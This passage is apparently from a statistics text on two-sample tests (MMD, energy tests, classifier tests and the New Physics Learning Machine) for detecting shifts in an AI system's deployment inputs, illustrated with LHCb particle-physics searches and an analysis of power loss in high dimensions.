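Machine-learning researchers usually run this test under the name *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. They start from a *kernel* k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and compute

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y).

The signs are opposite to those in the energy distance because similarity falls as distance grows. MMD gets its name from an equivalent definition, the largest difference between the averages of a function f under P and under Q, where f ranges over a set of functions that the kernel defines.

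Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that the two approaches coincide. Any kernel defines a distance,

ρ(x, y) = k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y),

and the energy distance computed with ρ is exactly 2 MMD². In the other direction, ordinary distance defines a kernel whose MMD gives the usual energy distance. The proof takes a few lines: substitute ρ into the energy distance, and the terms k(x, x) and k(y, y) cancel.

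For the Gaussian kernel, ρ = 2(1 − e^(−r²/2s²)). It grows with r, then levels off at 2 once two inputs are several widths apart. Beyond that, moving a group of deployment inputs further away barely changes the statistic. The width s therefore sets the scale on which the test measures differences.

"We used MMD" and "we used an energy test" can therefore describe the same test, and a reader needs to know the kernel or weighting function to judge either claim. The tester can choose the kernel, and Sejdinovic and colleagues found that other kernels in the family can be more powerful than ordinary distance. Kernels also exist for text strings and graphs, so the inputs need not be lists of numbers.

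If the tester tries ten widths and reports the smallest p-value, the rate of false alarms exceeds the stated level. To avoid this, she can choose the width on separate data, or she can use the largest standardized statistic over all ten widths as her T and repeat the whole search in every shuffle.

### Large samples

The number of distances grows with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 1,000 inputs have about 2 million pairs, and a laptop can store their distances once and add them up again for each shuffle. Two samples of 100,000 have about 20 billion pairs, whose distances take up 160 gigabytes at eight bytes each.

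Small p-values add to the computation because estimating them takes many shuffles. *Calculating p-values and their significances with the Energy Test for large datasets* (Barter, Burr and Parkes, 2018) gives an example from particle physics, where announcing a discovery conventionally requires a p-value below about 6 × 10⁻⁷. Reaching that threshold can take more than 1.7 million shuffles.

Physicists had tried to save time by running a few permutations, fitting a standard curve (the generalized extreme value distribution) to the results, and estimating small p-values from its tail. Barter and colleagues tested this shortcut with 5 million comparisons between pairs of samples, each containing 1,000 random points. The curve did not fit, and in this case it made extreme results look less significant than they were.

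Their replacement rests on a regularity. If P = Q and both samples have n points, then n times the statistic has nearly the same distribution for every n above about 100. A tester can use this as follows:

1. Compute the statistic T once on the full samples, and multiply it by n.
2. Draw two small samples at random from the pooled data, for example 500 points each.
3. Compute the statistic on the small samples and multiply it by 500.
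4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of results at least as large as the one from step 1.

With 100,000 points in each sample, a small comparison needs about one forty-thousandth as many distances as the full one, so a thousand small comparisons add about 2.5% to the computation needed to calculate T once. If the samples have different sizes, the tester has to shrink both by the same factor. If one user can send many messages, the tester has to keep each user's messages together when drawing and shuffling here too.

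Barter and colleagues supported the rule only with simulations. Zech (2018) gave an analytic argument for it in *Scaling property of the statistical Two-Sample Energy Test*. The random error of an average normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Under the null hypothesis, the leading errors in the three parts of the energy statistic cancel, and what remains shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so multiplying by n undoes the shrinkage. With 100 points in each sample, the rule's error in the standard deviation is only 0.25%, whatever the weighting function. The rest of the distribution follows the rule only for large n, and Barter and colleagues recommend checking the rule in each application. A very narrow kernel needs particular care because a small sample may contain hardly any pairs within its range.

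Other statistics take less computation. With one variable, sorting the points avoids having to compute the distance between every pair. *An Efficient and Distribution-Free Two-Sample Test Based on Energy Statistics* (2017) uses this by projecting the data onto random lines and computing the energy statistic on each. Aslan and Zech suggest merging nearby points into clusters, which saves time but makes differences smaller than a cluster harder to detect.

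### Two searches for a difference between matter and antimatter

The best-documented uses of the energy test come from LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Under *CP symmetry*, antiparticles in a mirror-image world behave exactly as particles do in this one. The D⁰ meson, a short-lived particle containing a charm quark, and its antiparticle can both decay into three pions. If CP symmetry holds, the division of energy among the pions follows the same distribution in both cases. Testing this is a two-sample problem, with D⁰ decays in one sample and anti-D⁰ decays in the other. Current theory predicts a difference of at most about one part in a thousand.

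LHCb published its first search as *Search for CP violation in D⁰→π⁻π⁺π⁰ decays with the energy test* (2014) and repeated it on newer data in *Search for CP violation in the phase space of D⁰→π⁻π⁺π⁰ decays* (2023). Both searches used a Gaussian weighting function. The neutral pion decays into two photons, which the detector records either separately or as one merged signal. The physicists combined decays of both kinds before testing.

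| | 2014 analysis | 2023 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Collision data, in inverse femtobarns | 2.0 | about 6 |
| Decays with separate photons | 416,000 | 1.71 million |
| Decays with merged photons | 247,000 | 0.76 million |
| Width of the Gaussian, in GeV²/c⁴ | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| p-value | 2.6% ± 0.5% | 62% |

The first p-value means that 26 of 1,000 permutations gave a larger statistic than the real labels. A monitoring team working at the 5% level would have raised an alarm. LHCb reported that the data were consistent with symmetry, because particle physicists require far smaller p-values before claiming an effect. The later result supports that caution. The later test used new, independent data, about four times as much as the first, so a real difference large enough to produce the first result should have shown up more clearly, but it was no longer there.

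LHCb has applied the test to other decays with similar caution. For a decay into four pions, *Search for CP violation in the phase space of D⁰→π⁺π⁻π⁺π⁻ decays* (2016) reports p-values of 4.6% and 0.6% for two kinds of asymmetry, and describes the second result as marginally consistent with symmetry. *Search for CP violation in the phase space of D⁰→K⁰_SK^±π^∓ decays* (2023) reports p-values of 70% and 66% for two related decays.

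The physicists could have tried several widths and reported only the one that gave the result they wanted. For the 2014 analysis, they chose the width using simulated data before they looked at the real result. They also published the p-values for other widths, which ranged from 1.7% to 4.6%. For the 2023 analysis, they tried 17 widths on simulated decays with known asymmetries. In the example they show, a width near 0.2 gave the smallest p-values for every asymmetry size.

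A few percent of collisions yielded more than one candidate decay, sometimes with almost identical coordinates, and the physicists kept one at random from each of these collisions. A difference between the total numbers of D⁰ and anti-D⁰ decays does not affect the test, because each term is an average. Likewise, an energy test on AI traffic does not detect a doubling in the number of requests if their mix stays the same.

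### Testing first where no difference is expected

A rejection could also have come from the detector responding differently to positive and negative particles. LHCb therefore ran the test on a *control sample*, data that should show the detector's flaws but not the effect under study. It used decays of the D⁰ into a kaon and two pions, where physicists expect negligible CP violation. Positive and negative kaons interact differently with the detector's material, so instrumental differences should be larger in this decay than in the three-pion decay.

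In 2014, the physicists split the control data into eight parts, each about as large as the real sample. The p-values ran from 3% to 74%. If the null hypothesis is true in all eight parts, there is a 22% chance that at least one p-value is 3% or lower, so the lowest value is little cause for concern.

The right check is whether the p-values, taken together, look evenly spread between 0 and 1. For the 2023 analysis, the physicists again used eight parts, this time splitting 19 million control decays, and combined the p-values into −2 Σ ln p. If all the null hypotheses are true and the parts are independent, this sum follows a χ² distribution with 16 degrees of freedom. They got 16.4, close to the expected 16. They also tried four parts of twice the size, to look for biases too small to appear in the real sample, and found no sign of a problem there either.

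One control failed, with p-values below 1%, when the physicists kept only decays in which a kaon or charged pion had set off a particular part of the recording system. The small p-values disappeared when they required the pion to have set it off. They concluded that the kaon, which is absent from the three-pion decay, caused the difference.

Anyone testing AI inputs should do the same before comparing the evaluation data with deployment. The control has to preserve whatever could create a spurious difference. Splitting one log at random checks little beyond the test's code, because random halves are exchangeable by construction. If reference inputs and deployment inputs pass through different software, the team can assign one week's users at random to the two pipelines and compare the outputs. A rejection then points to the software, which may strip line breaks in one pipeline and keep them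 in the other. To check for ordinary variation over time, the team can compare pairs of weeks with no known relevant change, using a fresh pair each time so that the p-values stay independent.

These control comparisons should use samples as large as those in the real test, because a small control can miss a bias that a large test will detect. The team should also assess the p-values together. Under Fisher's method, eight p-values of 0.15 give a statistic of 30.4, above the 5% threshold of 26.3, though none is significant alone.

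Controls measure false alarms but not power. To estimate power, LHCb simulated 500 data sets with one particular asymmetry, a phase shift of 0.9 degrees in the main decay route, and found that its 2023 test would reach at least three standard deviations 95% of the time. The test was insensitive to shifts below 0.5 degrees. Two numbers fully describe each of these decays, but a numerical representation of a prompt can have thousands of coordinates, and good power in two dimensions does not carry over to that many.

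## Running a classifier test

A classifier test trains a program to tell reference inputs from deployment inputs, then checks whether the program does better than guessing. In an energy test, the tester fixes the distance or kernel in advance, and each variable counts according to its scale, whereas a classifier can learn from the data which variables matter. If more of the pharmacy's customers start asking about drug doses, a classifier can learn to look for the word "milligrams" and ignore the rest of the message.

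The procedure that Friedman presented to physicists in 2003 has four steps:

1. Pool the two samples, and label every input with the sample it came from.
2. Train a classifier on the labelled inputs.
3. Use the classifier to give each input a score, which is higher the more the input looks like deployment.
4. Compare the reference scores with the deployment scores, using any two-sample test for a single variable.

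The classifier reduces an input with thousands of variables to one number, and a standard test can handle one number. Suppose a classifier has learned from earlier messages to the pharmacy, and eight new messages get these scores:

| Sample | Scores |
|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 |
| Deployment | 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 |

The Mann–Whitney test ranks all eight scores together. The deployment messages have ranks 4, 5, 7 and 8, which add up to 24. Of the 70 ways to choose four ranks out of eight, only four give a sum of at least 24, so p = 4/70, or about 0.057.

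Any classifier will do, from logistic regression to a fine-tuned language model, but the choice affects the test's power. Friedman recommends nearest-neighbour or kernel methods if the distributions differ on a large share of the variables, and decision trees if they differ on only a few. For example, customers starting to dictate their messages would change many variables a little, while a script adding the same tracking code to every message would change a few variables a lot.

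As with the width of a kernel, a tester who tries several classifiers should choose among them on the training data alone.

### The best possible score and the best possible accuracy

Let p(x) and q(x) be the probability densities of an input x under the reference and deployment distributions. If the samples are equally large, the probability that x came from deployment is

q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

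This depends on x only through the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) and increases with it. With unlimited data, an ideal classifier would therefore rank inputs by their likelihood ratios.

A tester who knew both distributions would use the same quantity. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the most powerful test against a specific alternative multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the deployment inputs and rejects when the product is large. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the ideal score for one input is log(q(x)/p(x)). Many classifiers estimate this number directly, as the *logit*.

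The best possible accuracy has a simple formula too. The ideal classifier answers "deployment" on the set A of inputs where q(x) is larger than p(x), and "reference" everywhere else. It is right about a share Q(A) of deployment inputs and a share 1 − P(A) of reference inputs, so with equal numbers of each its accuracy is

½Q(A) + ½(1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½(Q(A) − P(A)).

No other set gives a larger difference between the two probabilities, so Q(A) − P(A) is the total variation distance, and

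best accuracy = ½ + ½ × total variation distance.

Suppose dose questions rise from 10% to 50% of the pharmacy's traffic and nothing else changes. The distance is 0.4, so no classifier can exceed 70% accuracy. The ideal classifier answers "deployment" for every dose question and "reference" for everything else, which is right for 50% of the deployment inputs and 90% of the reference inputs. It will always make many mistakes, because some dose questions arrived before the change and questions about opening hours still arrive after it.

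Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this relation in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* to check whether two sets of road tests exposed a self-driving car to similar traffic. They point out that any classifier gives a lower bound on the total variation distance. For example, if its true accuracy is 53%, the distance is at least 0.06. Poor accuracy gives no upper bound, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

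### How much accuracy is enough

In the simplest version of the test, as Grosso and colleagues describe it, the tester splits both samples in half, trains a classifier on the first halves and measures its accuracy on the second halves. David Lopez-Paz and Maxime Oquab studied this version in a 2017 paper, and researchers have often used it to check whether a classifier can tell a generative model's output from real data.

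Suppose each held-out half contains 1,000 inputs. If P = Q, each of the 2,000 guesses is right with probability ½, and the accuracy has a standard deviation of

√(0.25/2,000) = 0.0112.

At the 5% level, the test rejects when the accuracy exceeds 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.0112, or about 0.518. To exceed this threshold 80% of the time, the classifier needs a true accuracy 0.84 standard deviations higher, or about 0.528. The total variation distance must then be at least 0.056, and more if the classifier is less accurate than the ideal one.

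The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

| Held-out inputs per sample | Accuracy needed to reject | True accuracy needed for 80% power | Smallest total variation distance that allows this | p-value if the observed accuracy is 53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.8% | 58.8% | 0.176 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 51.8% | 52.8% | 0.056 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.9% | 0.018 | about 10⁻¹⁷ |

With 10,000 held-out inputs in each sample, an accuracy of 53% is overwhelming evidence that P and Q differ, even though it would be a poor result for a spam filter. Grosso and colleagues warn that researchers sometimes confuse the accuracy with the p-value. In a hard problem the accuracy is nearly always close to 50%, and the evidence comes from the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce an accuracy at least that high.

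The p-value is a poor measure of the size of a shift. On artificial data with a small local difference, Lu and colleagues got an accuracy of 53.1% and a p-value of 0.012. A much larger difference raised the accuracy to 64.9%, but the p-value was still 0.012, probably because that was the smallest value the number of shuffles allowed.

A report should therefore give the accuracy with its uncertainty as well as the p-value. If the observed accuracy is 53% with 1,000 held-out inputs in each sample, an approximate 95% lower limit on the true accuracy is 51.2%, so the total variation distance is at least 0.023. If the samples differ in size, the tester should compute the accuracy on each sample and average the two.

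### Held-out data, retraining or cross-fitting

A flexible classifier can memorise its training inputs and label nearly all of them correctly even if P = Q. Friedman therefore allows the standard tables for one-variable tests only if separate data train the classifier and supply the scores. A tester can keep the level right in three ways:

| Method | Inputs that train each classifier | Inputs that enter the statistic | Classifiers to train |
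|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out half | Half | The other half | 1 |
| Retrain after every shuffle | All | All | 1,000, with 999 shuffles |
| Cross-fit with ten folds | 90% | All | 10 with a formula for the p-value, or 10,000 with 999 shuffles |

Holding out half the data takes the least computation. In *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (Cheng and Cloninger, 2019), the tester scores each held-out input once and then shuffles only the labels. The classifier was not trained on those inputs, so it does not need retraining, and hundreds of shuffles take almost no time.

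The split between training and test data has to keep each customer's messages together. Suppose one customer wrote 40 of the deployment messages and none of the reference messages. If the classifier trains on 20 of them, it can learn her spelling habits and recognise the other 20 in the test data. Test accuracy then rises even if new customers write exactly as the old ones did.

With retraining, the tester shuffles the labels of the whole pool, trains a new classifier on the shuffled labels and computes the statistic again. Each new classifier can memorise noise just as the original could, so the test has the correct level. At one minute per training, 999 shuffles take almost 17 hours.

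A test with the correct level can still have little power. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2017) describes how a classifier with many variables and few data points can reach 100% accuracy on its training data with the real labels and with every shuffled set. The real accuracy then never stands out, and the test's power tends to zero. Retraining works only if the tester restricts the classifier enough that it cannot memorise its training data.

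Cross-fitting divides the data into, say, ten folds. The tester trains ten classifiers, each on nine folds, and uses each one to score the remaining fold. Every input then contributes to both the training and the result. But the ten training sets overlap heavily, so the errors in different folds are correlated, and the standard deviation of 0.0112 from the example above no longer applies. The tester needs either a formula that accounts for the overlap or a full round of cross-fitting for every shuffle.

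### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each score falls, not on how far it is from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, six of the eight messages in the first example are classified correctly. Of the 70 ways to relabel them, 17 get at least six right, so p = 17/70, or about 0.24. The test on the ranks of the same eight scores gave p = 0.057.

How much power is lost by testing accuracy instead of the scores themselves depends on the shift. If a bell curve shifts slightly and the classifier is already set to the right direction, an accuracy test needs about 57% more data than a comparison of average scores. The loss is far larger when the shift comes from a small group of very unusual inputs. Suppose 30 of 1,000 held-out deployment messages are in Polish, no reference message is, and the other messages come from the same distribution as before. A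 classifier that recognises all the Polish messages but guesses on the rest has an expected accuracy of 50.75%, and the accuracy test rejects only about 16% of the time. Yet the 30 highest scores all belong to deployment messages, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a billion shuffles. The accuracy test usually misses the shift because random errors on the other 1,970 reference and deployment messages obscure it.

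Neuroscientists often use accuracy tests to find out whether a brain region responds differently to two kinds of sound. Rosenblatt and colleagues compared accuracy tests with tests for a difference between averages. They reanalysed scans of about 200 people, each of whom had heard 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. With the same shuffling scheme and control of false discoveries, a test on averages found 1,232 regions that responded differently. An accuracy test found 441, of which 399 were also found by the test on averages.

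They give several reasons for the loss:

- With 40 trials, the accuracy can take only 41 values, so a test usually cannot use its full 5% level. A test on 40 independent guesses, for example, has to require 26 right answers, which happens by chance 4.0% of the time, because 25 would happen 7.7% of the time.
- Held-out data do not train the classifier, and training data do not enter the accuracy.
- The settings that make a classifier predict well can suppress differences that a test could have used.

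The low power of accuracy tests cannot be due mainly to the limited number of values accuracy can take. In simulations with 40 points and 23 variables, Rosenblatt and colleagues broke ties at random, which lets a test use its full significance level, and the accuracy tests hardly improved.

Rosenblatt and colleagues analyse a standard case in which both distributions are bell curves that differ only in their means. They calculate that an accuracy test that holds out half the data needs at least 6.3 times as much data as a test on averages to reach the same power in large samples. They acknowledge that this case favours tests on averages, and most of their other simulations also shift the averages. When the shift lay in directions where the data vary little, neither kind of test was clearly better.

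These results are a reason not to use accuracy as the test statistic, but a tester can keep the classifier and use its full scores. Cheng and Cloninger average the classifier's logits over the held-out inputs in each sample and use the difference between the two averages as the statistic. With an ideal classifier, this difference estimates the sum of the two KL divergences between the distributions, one in each direction. Each KL divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio under one of the distributions and measures how easily an ideal test can tell them apart.

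They compared the logit test with the accuracy test on three changes to a standard bell curve. The two tests had similar power when the mean shifted. The logit test had more power when the curve became wider, and its advantage was largest when a small bump appeared in the tail, which is the one-variable version of the Polish messages.

Both classifier tests had to use half of their data for training. Kernel tests that used all the data without a split beat them on the shifted mean and the wider curve. On the bump, which is a local difference, the logit test beat these kernel tests once the total sample exceeded about 200 points.

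Accuracy is still the right statistic if the question is about a particular classifier, for example whether a filter already in use can separate two kinds of traffic. To find out whether P and Q differ at all, the tester should use the ranks or the logits.

### The New Physics Learning Machine

D'Agnolo and Wulzer (2018) designed the New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM) in *Learning New Physics from a Machine*. NPLM fits the data by multiplying the reference density p(x) by e^f(x), where f is a neural network. It uses the full scores and all the data. After training, f estimates log(q(x)/p(x)), where q(x) is the density of the data, so the method trains a classifier even though its purpose is to fit a density.

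With n reference inputs and m deployment inputs, the statistic is

t = 2 [ Σ f(y) − (m/n) Σ (e^f(x) − 1) ],

where the first sum runs over the deployment inputs y and the second over the reference inputs x. The first sum grows when f is high where deployment inputs lie. The second subtracts the number of extra inputs that f predicts, so the network cannot raise t by making f high everywhere. If f is zero throughout, t is zero.

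Suppose f is constant within one group of messages. If the reference sample predicts E messages in this group and O arrive, the best constant is log(O/E), and the group contributes

2 [ O log(O/E) − (O − E) ].

If we expect 2 messages in Polish based on the logs and 12 arrive, the contribution is 23. If we expect 1,000 questions about opening hours and 1,010 arrive, the contribution is 0.1. Both groups have ten extra messages, but that is well within ordinary variation for a group of 1,000.

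NPLM computes t on the same data that trained the network, so t is positive even if P = Q. To learn how large t gets by chance, D'Agnolo and Wulzer generate artificial deployment samples from the reference distribution, train a new network on each one and record t. The p-value is the share of these values at least as large as the t from the real deployment sample.

An AI team would have to draw these artificial samples from its logs. Drawing a thousand samples of 1,000 inputs each without repeats requires a million reference inputs, besides the reference sample itself. A team with fewer inputs can use Friedman's procedure of shuffling the labels and retraining the classifier.

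A thousand artificial samples cannot establish a p-value much below 0.001, and physicists need far smaller ones. D'Agnolo and Wulzer noticed that when P = Q, t roughly followed a χ² distribution with 13 degrees of freedom, the same as the number of adjustable parameters in their network. They used this curve to estimate smaller p-values. In later versions of NPLM, the tester limits the size of the network's weights, choosing the limit so that the values of t from the artificial samples match the χ² curve. The tester does this using only reference data, before looking at the deployment sample.

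The trained network also helps explain a rejection. Inputs with high values of f are more common in deployment than in the reference sample, and inputs with very negative values are less common.

### How NPLM compares with the accuracy test

Grosso and colleagues compared NPLM with Lopez-Paz and Oquab's accuracy test in several experiments. The first, taken from Lopez-Paz and Oquab's paper, used one sample from a normal distribution and another from a similar distribution with heavier tails. NPLM missed the difference much less often. They then tested problems from physics, including a group in which the reference distribution falls exponentially, with about 2,000 expected events in the data and 200,000 in the reference sample. They changed this distribution in five ways and compared NPLM with an ideal test that is given the exact change.

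The results are median Z-scores, which express a p-value as a number of standard deviations. A Z-score of 2.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006, and a Z-score of 4.7 to about one in a million.

| Change to the exponential distribution | Ideal test | NPLM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 extra events in a narrow peak far out in the tail | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| 90 extra events spread over the tail | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| More events in the tail, fewer elsewhere, same total | 4.4 | 3.0 |
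| 90 extra events in a narrow peak where data are plentiful | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| No events beyond a cut-off in the tail | 4.5 | 2.6 |

NPLM reached between half and three quarters of the ideal Z-score without prior information about the change. The accuracy test had lower power than NPLM for all five changes. For the ten-event peak, its power was no higher than its false-alarm rate. The reference distribution predicts only about two events near that peak, so ten more are conspicuous there, but they hardly change the overall accuracy. The accuracy test often had less power than a test that only counted the total number of events.

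Grosso and colleagues next changed one part of NPLM at a time. In a problem with five variables, they trained the network on half of the data sample and computed t on the other half. The power fell to about the same level as when they discarded half of the data. The network learned from the training half, but only the other half contributed to t. Even with this split, NPLM had more power than the accuracy test, so the split explains only part of the difference between the two tests.

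They also kept NPLM's training but replaced its test statistic. Accuracy and AUROC failed badly when the difference came from a small group of events. One-variable tests on the scores did better in some problems, but none did well in all. The choice of one-variable test matters for small, concentrated shifts, though Friedman had expected it to make little difference, which may be true for broad shifts.

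These results come from a group that includes Andrea Wulzer, one of NPLM's inventors, and most of the problems had appeared in earlier NPLM papers. The group acknowledges that other problems could change the ranking. The ranking already changed on the problem closest to monitoring an AI system, where accuracy and AUROC had more power than the likelihood ratio. That problem used measurements from a working particle detector, with 250 data points and 2,000 reference points, and the faults came from lowering a voltage or a threshold. Grosso and colleagues do not fully understand why accuracy and AUROC did better, but suggest that 250 points may be too few to estimate the likelihood ratio well.

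NPLM also takes more computation than simpler tests. Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025), in *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*, compared a kernel version with five tests that require no training, including MMD. NPLM usually ranked first or second. On Gaussian data with 20 correlated variables and 20,000 points in each sample, it detected changes in the correlations about one nineteenth as large as the smallest that MMD could detect. One NPLM test took 4.4 seconds and one MMD test took 0.23 seconds, a difference that matters when finding the threshold takes thousands of runs.

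### Recovering the lost half with cross-fitting

Lei (2026), in *Neural-network-powered new-physics searches by predictive goodness of fit*, objects to two parts of NPLM. First, the theorem behind the χ² curve requires conditions that neural networks violate. For example, when P = Q, many settings of the network's weights describe the data equally well. Second, the limit on the weights is set to make the p-value correct, so a tester cannot adjust that limit to make the network better at finding a signal. These objections apply to p-values from the χ² curve. A p-value computed directly by retraining on artificial samples does not need the theorem.

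Lei's alternative uses held-out data without discarding half of them:

1. Divide the data into ten folds.
2. For each fold, train a network f on the other nine.
3. Add up f over the events in the held-out fold, and subtract the sum that the reference distribution predicts.
4. Add the ten differences, divide by an estimated standard error, and compare the result with a standard bell curve.

The subtraction in step 3 corrects a weakness of earlier tests on held-out data. A network that has learned noise predicts new data worse than the reference distribution does, so the held-out likelihood ratio tends to favour the reference, and a test that compares the ratio with a fixed threshold rejects too rarely. Lei subtracts what the same network would give on reference data from the held-out sum, so learning noise does not bias the result.

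The standard error in step 4 is harder to get right. When P = Q, the networks have only noise to learn, and any two of them share most of their training data. Lei adds a term for the correlation this creates. On a simulated problem with five variables, a nominal 5% test gave false alarms 9% to 11% of the time without that term and 3.5% to 5.75% of the time with it. On a one-variable problem, the corrected rates ranged from 3.0% to 7.0%. Each rate comes from 400 simulated data sets and is uncertain by about 1.1 percentage points, so nearly all the corrected rates are consistent with 5%. No theorem yet covers the case where the networks learn only noise, so the evidence for the correction comes from these simulations.

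The power was higher than NPLM's for some signals and lower for others:

| Signal | Lei's median Z-score | NPLM's median Z-score | Power of Lei's test at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow peak from a new particle, five variables | 2.8 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Broad distortion, five variables | 7.0 | 5.1 | 100% |
| Broad excess in the tail, one variable | 1.2 | 1.9 | 36% |

Lei took the NPLM figures from an earlier paper and did not rerun the method. Lei's networks for the five-variable problem were also trained for 3,000 passes through the data, compared with at least 500,000 for NPLM. The table therefore does not show how much of the lost power cross-fitting recovers. Measuring that would require training the same network with a single split, with ten folds and on all the data.

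Lei shows that a tester can adjust the network without invalidating the p-value. In the five-variable problem, loosening the limit on the weights raised the median Z-score for the broad distortion from about 7 to about 9, while the false-alarm rate stayed between 4.0% and 6.5%. Training all ten networks took about half a minute on one graphics processor, whereas a single NPLM training takes a few hours on an ordinary processor.

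Teams that monitor AI systems cannot always use Lei's formula. It assumes independent events, but chatbot users send many related messages. Its correction term also depends on how the trained network responds to small changes in its training data. Lei computes this response for networks with up to 96 parameters, but doing so would be very difficult for a fine-tuned language model with billions.

If a team has plenty of deployment data, the simplest approach is to train the classifier on half the data, compare average logits on the other half, and shuffle whole users. If data are scarce, the team can cross-fit a small classifier, such as logistic regression, and retrain it for every shuffle. If each training run takes one second, ten folds and 999 shuffles take under three hours.

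## How energy tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows

An energy test includes every coordinate of an input, whether or not that coordinate has changed. This reduces the test's power only slightly when there are two coordinates, as in the LHCb searches. When there are thousands, random differences in the unchanged coordinates can hide a real change in another.

In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argue that the power of distance and kernel tests falls as the number of dimensions grows, and that people believed otherwise partly because of how they had set up their simulations. As an example of the opposing view, they quote a tutorial in which Székely described the power of distance correlation, a related method that tests whether two variables are independent, as "very good especially for high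 dimensions".

### Fair alternatives

A one-dimensional experiment might compare two bell curves with variance 1, one centred at 0 and the other at 1. Repeating it in d dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction and the first curve centred at the origin, requires choosing where to centre the second. According to Reddi and colleagues, Gretton and his co-authors chose (1, 1, …, 1) in one 2012 paper and found that extra dimensions hardly affected the power of MMD. In another paper from the same year they chose (1, 0, …, 0), and the power fell quickly. Neither paper explained the choice.

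The KL divergence between two such bell curves is half the squared distance between their centres. The divergence is 0.5 for every d when the centre is at (1, 0, …, 0), but d/2 when the centre is at (1, 1, …, 1). When d is 1,000, the latter is 500, and an ideal test that knew both distributions could distinguish them using a single input. Power stayed high in the first simulation because each added dimension made the problem easier.

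Reddi and colleagues call a series of alternatives *fair* if the KL divergence stays constant as the number of dimensions d grows. These problems are all equally hard for the ideal test, so any loss of power comes from the test being used or from not knowing where the difference lies.

Real monitoring can resemble either simulation. Suppose a team describes each message to the pharmacy's assistant with 1,000 numbers instead of 100. If the 900 new numbers are unaffected by the change in traffic and unrelated to the numbers that are affected, the KL divergence stays the same, and the team has only added noise. If each new number also shifts a little, the divergence grows. Fair alternatives isolate the effect of the extra dimensions on power, but a team can't use them to find out which case it is in.

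### Deriving the loss

Let P and Q be bell curves with variance 1 in every direction, and let δ be the distance between their centres. Use the Gaussian kernel e^(−r²/γ²), where r is the distance between two inputs (in the earlier notation, γ² = 2s²). The *median rule* sets γ to the median distance between pooled inputs. The squared distance between two inputs from the same distribution averages 2d, so the rule gives γ² ≈ 2d when δ is small. MMD² then follows in three steps:

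1. For two inputs from the same distribution, the average of the kernel is (1 + 2/d)^(−d/2), which is close to 1/e for large d.
2. For one input from each distribution, the average is smaller by a factor of e^(−δ²/(2d + 4)).
3. MMD² is twice the difference between these averages. For small δ, this is about δ²/((d + 2)e).

So MMD² shrinks roughly as 1/d, even though the KL divergence δ²/2 is constant. Reddi and colleagues offer this as the likely reason for the loss of power, but power depends on how large MMD² is compared with its random variation when P = Q, not on its size alone. If the tester multiplied the kernel by d, MMD² would stop shrinking, but every shuffled value would also be multiplied by d, so the p-value would not change.

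That variation shrinks too. With n inputs in each sample, a variance formula from Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, gives a standard deviation of about √8/(e·n·√d). Dividing MMD² by it gives

ratio ≈ nδ²/√(8d).

MMD² falls as 1/d but its standard deviation falls only as 1/√d, so the ratio of the two falls as 1/√d. For δ = 0.2 and n = 1,000, going from 100 to 10,000 dimensions divides MMD² by about 98 and its standard deviation by 10, so the ratio drops from 1.4 to 0.14. If δ² grew in proportion to √d instead of staying fixed, MMD² would still shrink but the ratio would not change.

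A bound on estimation error that holds in every dimension doesn't guarantee that a test can detect a small difference. The error in estimating MMD² from n inputs has an upper bound proportional to 1/√n, whatever the dimension. *Sharp Rates of MMD Empirical Estimation with Power Kernels* (2026) describes this as one of the main practical advantages of energy distances over Wasserstein distances, another family of distances between distributions. It helps when the goal is to estimate the distance. But with 1,000 inputs, 1/√n is about 0.03, while MMD² in the example with 1,000 dimensions is 0.000015, so a bound of that size can't show whether the true value is zero.

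### The running example in numbers

The cause of the power loss is easier to see in a simpler statistic, the squared distance between the two sample averages multiplied by n/2. If P = Q, each coordinate contributes the square of a standard normal variable, so the statistic follows a χ² distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). A shift of length δ raises the mean by nδ²/2, or 20 in the example.

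With 10 dimensions, the standard deviation is 4.5, so an extra 20 is easy to notice. With 10,000 dimensions, the shift still adds 20, but noise from the 9,999 unchanged coordinates raises the standard deviation to 141, which makes the shift much harder to notice.

This statistic can stand in for the energy test and MMD when only the means differ. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) proves that all three have the same power in the limit of many dimensions and inputs. The proof covers Gaussian kernels much wider than the median rule suggests, and a similarly adjusted energy distance. The paper's simulations support the same conclusion for the median rule and the ordinary energy distance.

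Under the alternative, the stand-in follows a *noncentral* χ² distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared normal variables whose means are not all zero. At the 5% level, it gives:

| Dimensions | Power with 1,000 inputs per sample | Inputs per sample needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 810 |
| 100 | 38% | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 5,800 |
| 10,000 | 7% | 18,000 |

The normal approximation that Ramdas and colleagues use gives powers of 90%, 42%, 12% and 7%. A test along the known direction of the shift has a power of 99.8% in every row and needs about 310 inputs per sample to reach 80% power. For large d, the sample size the energy test needs grows as √d, so a hundred times as many dimensions require about ten times as many inputs.

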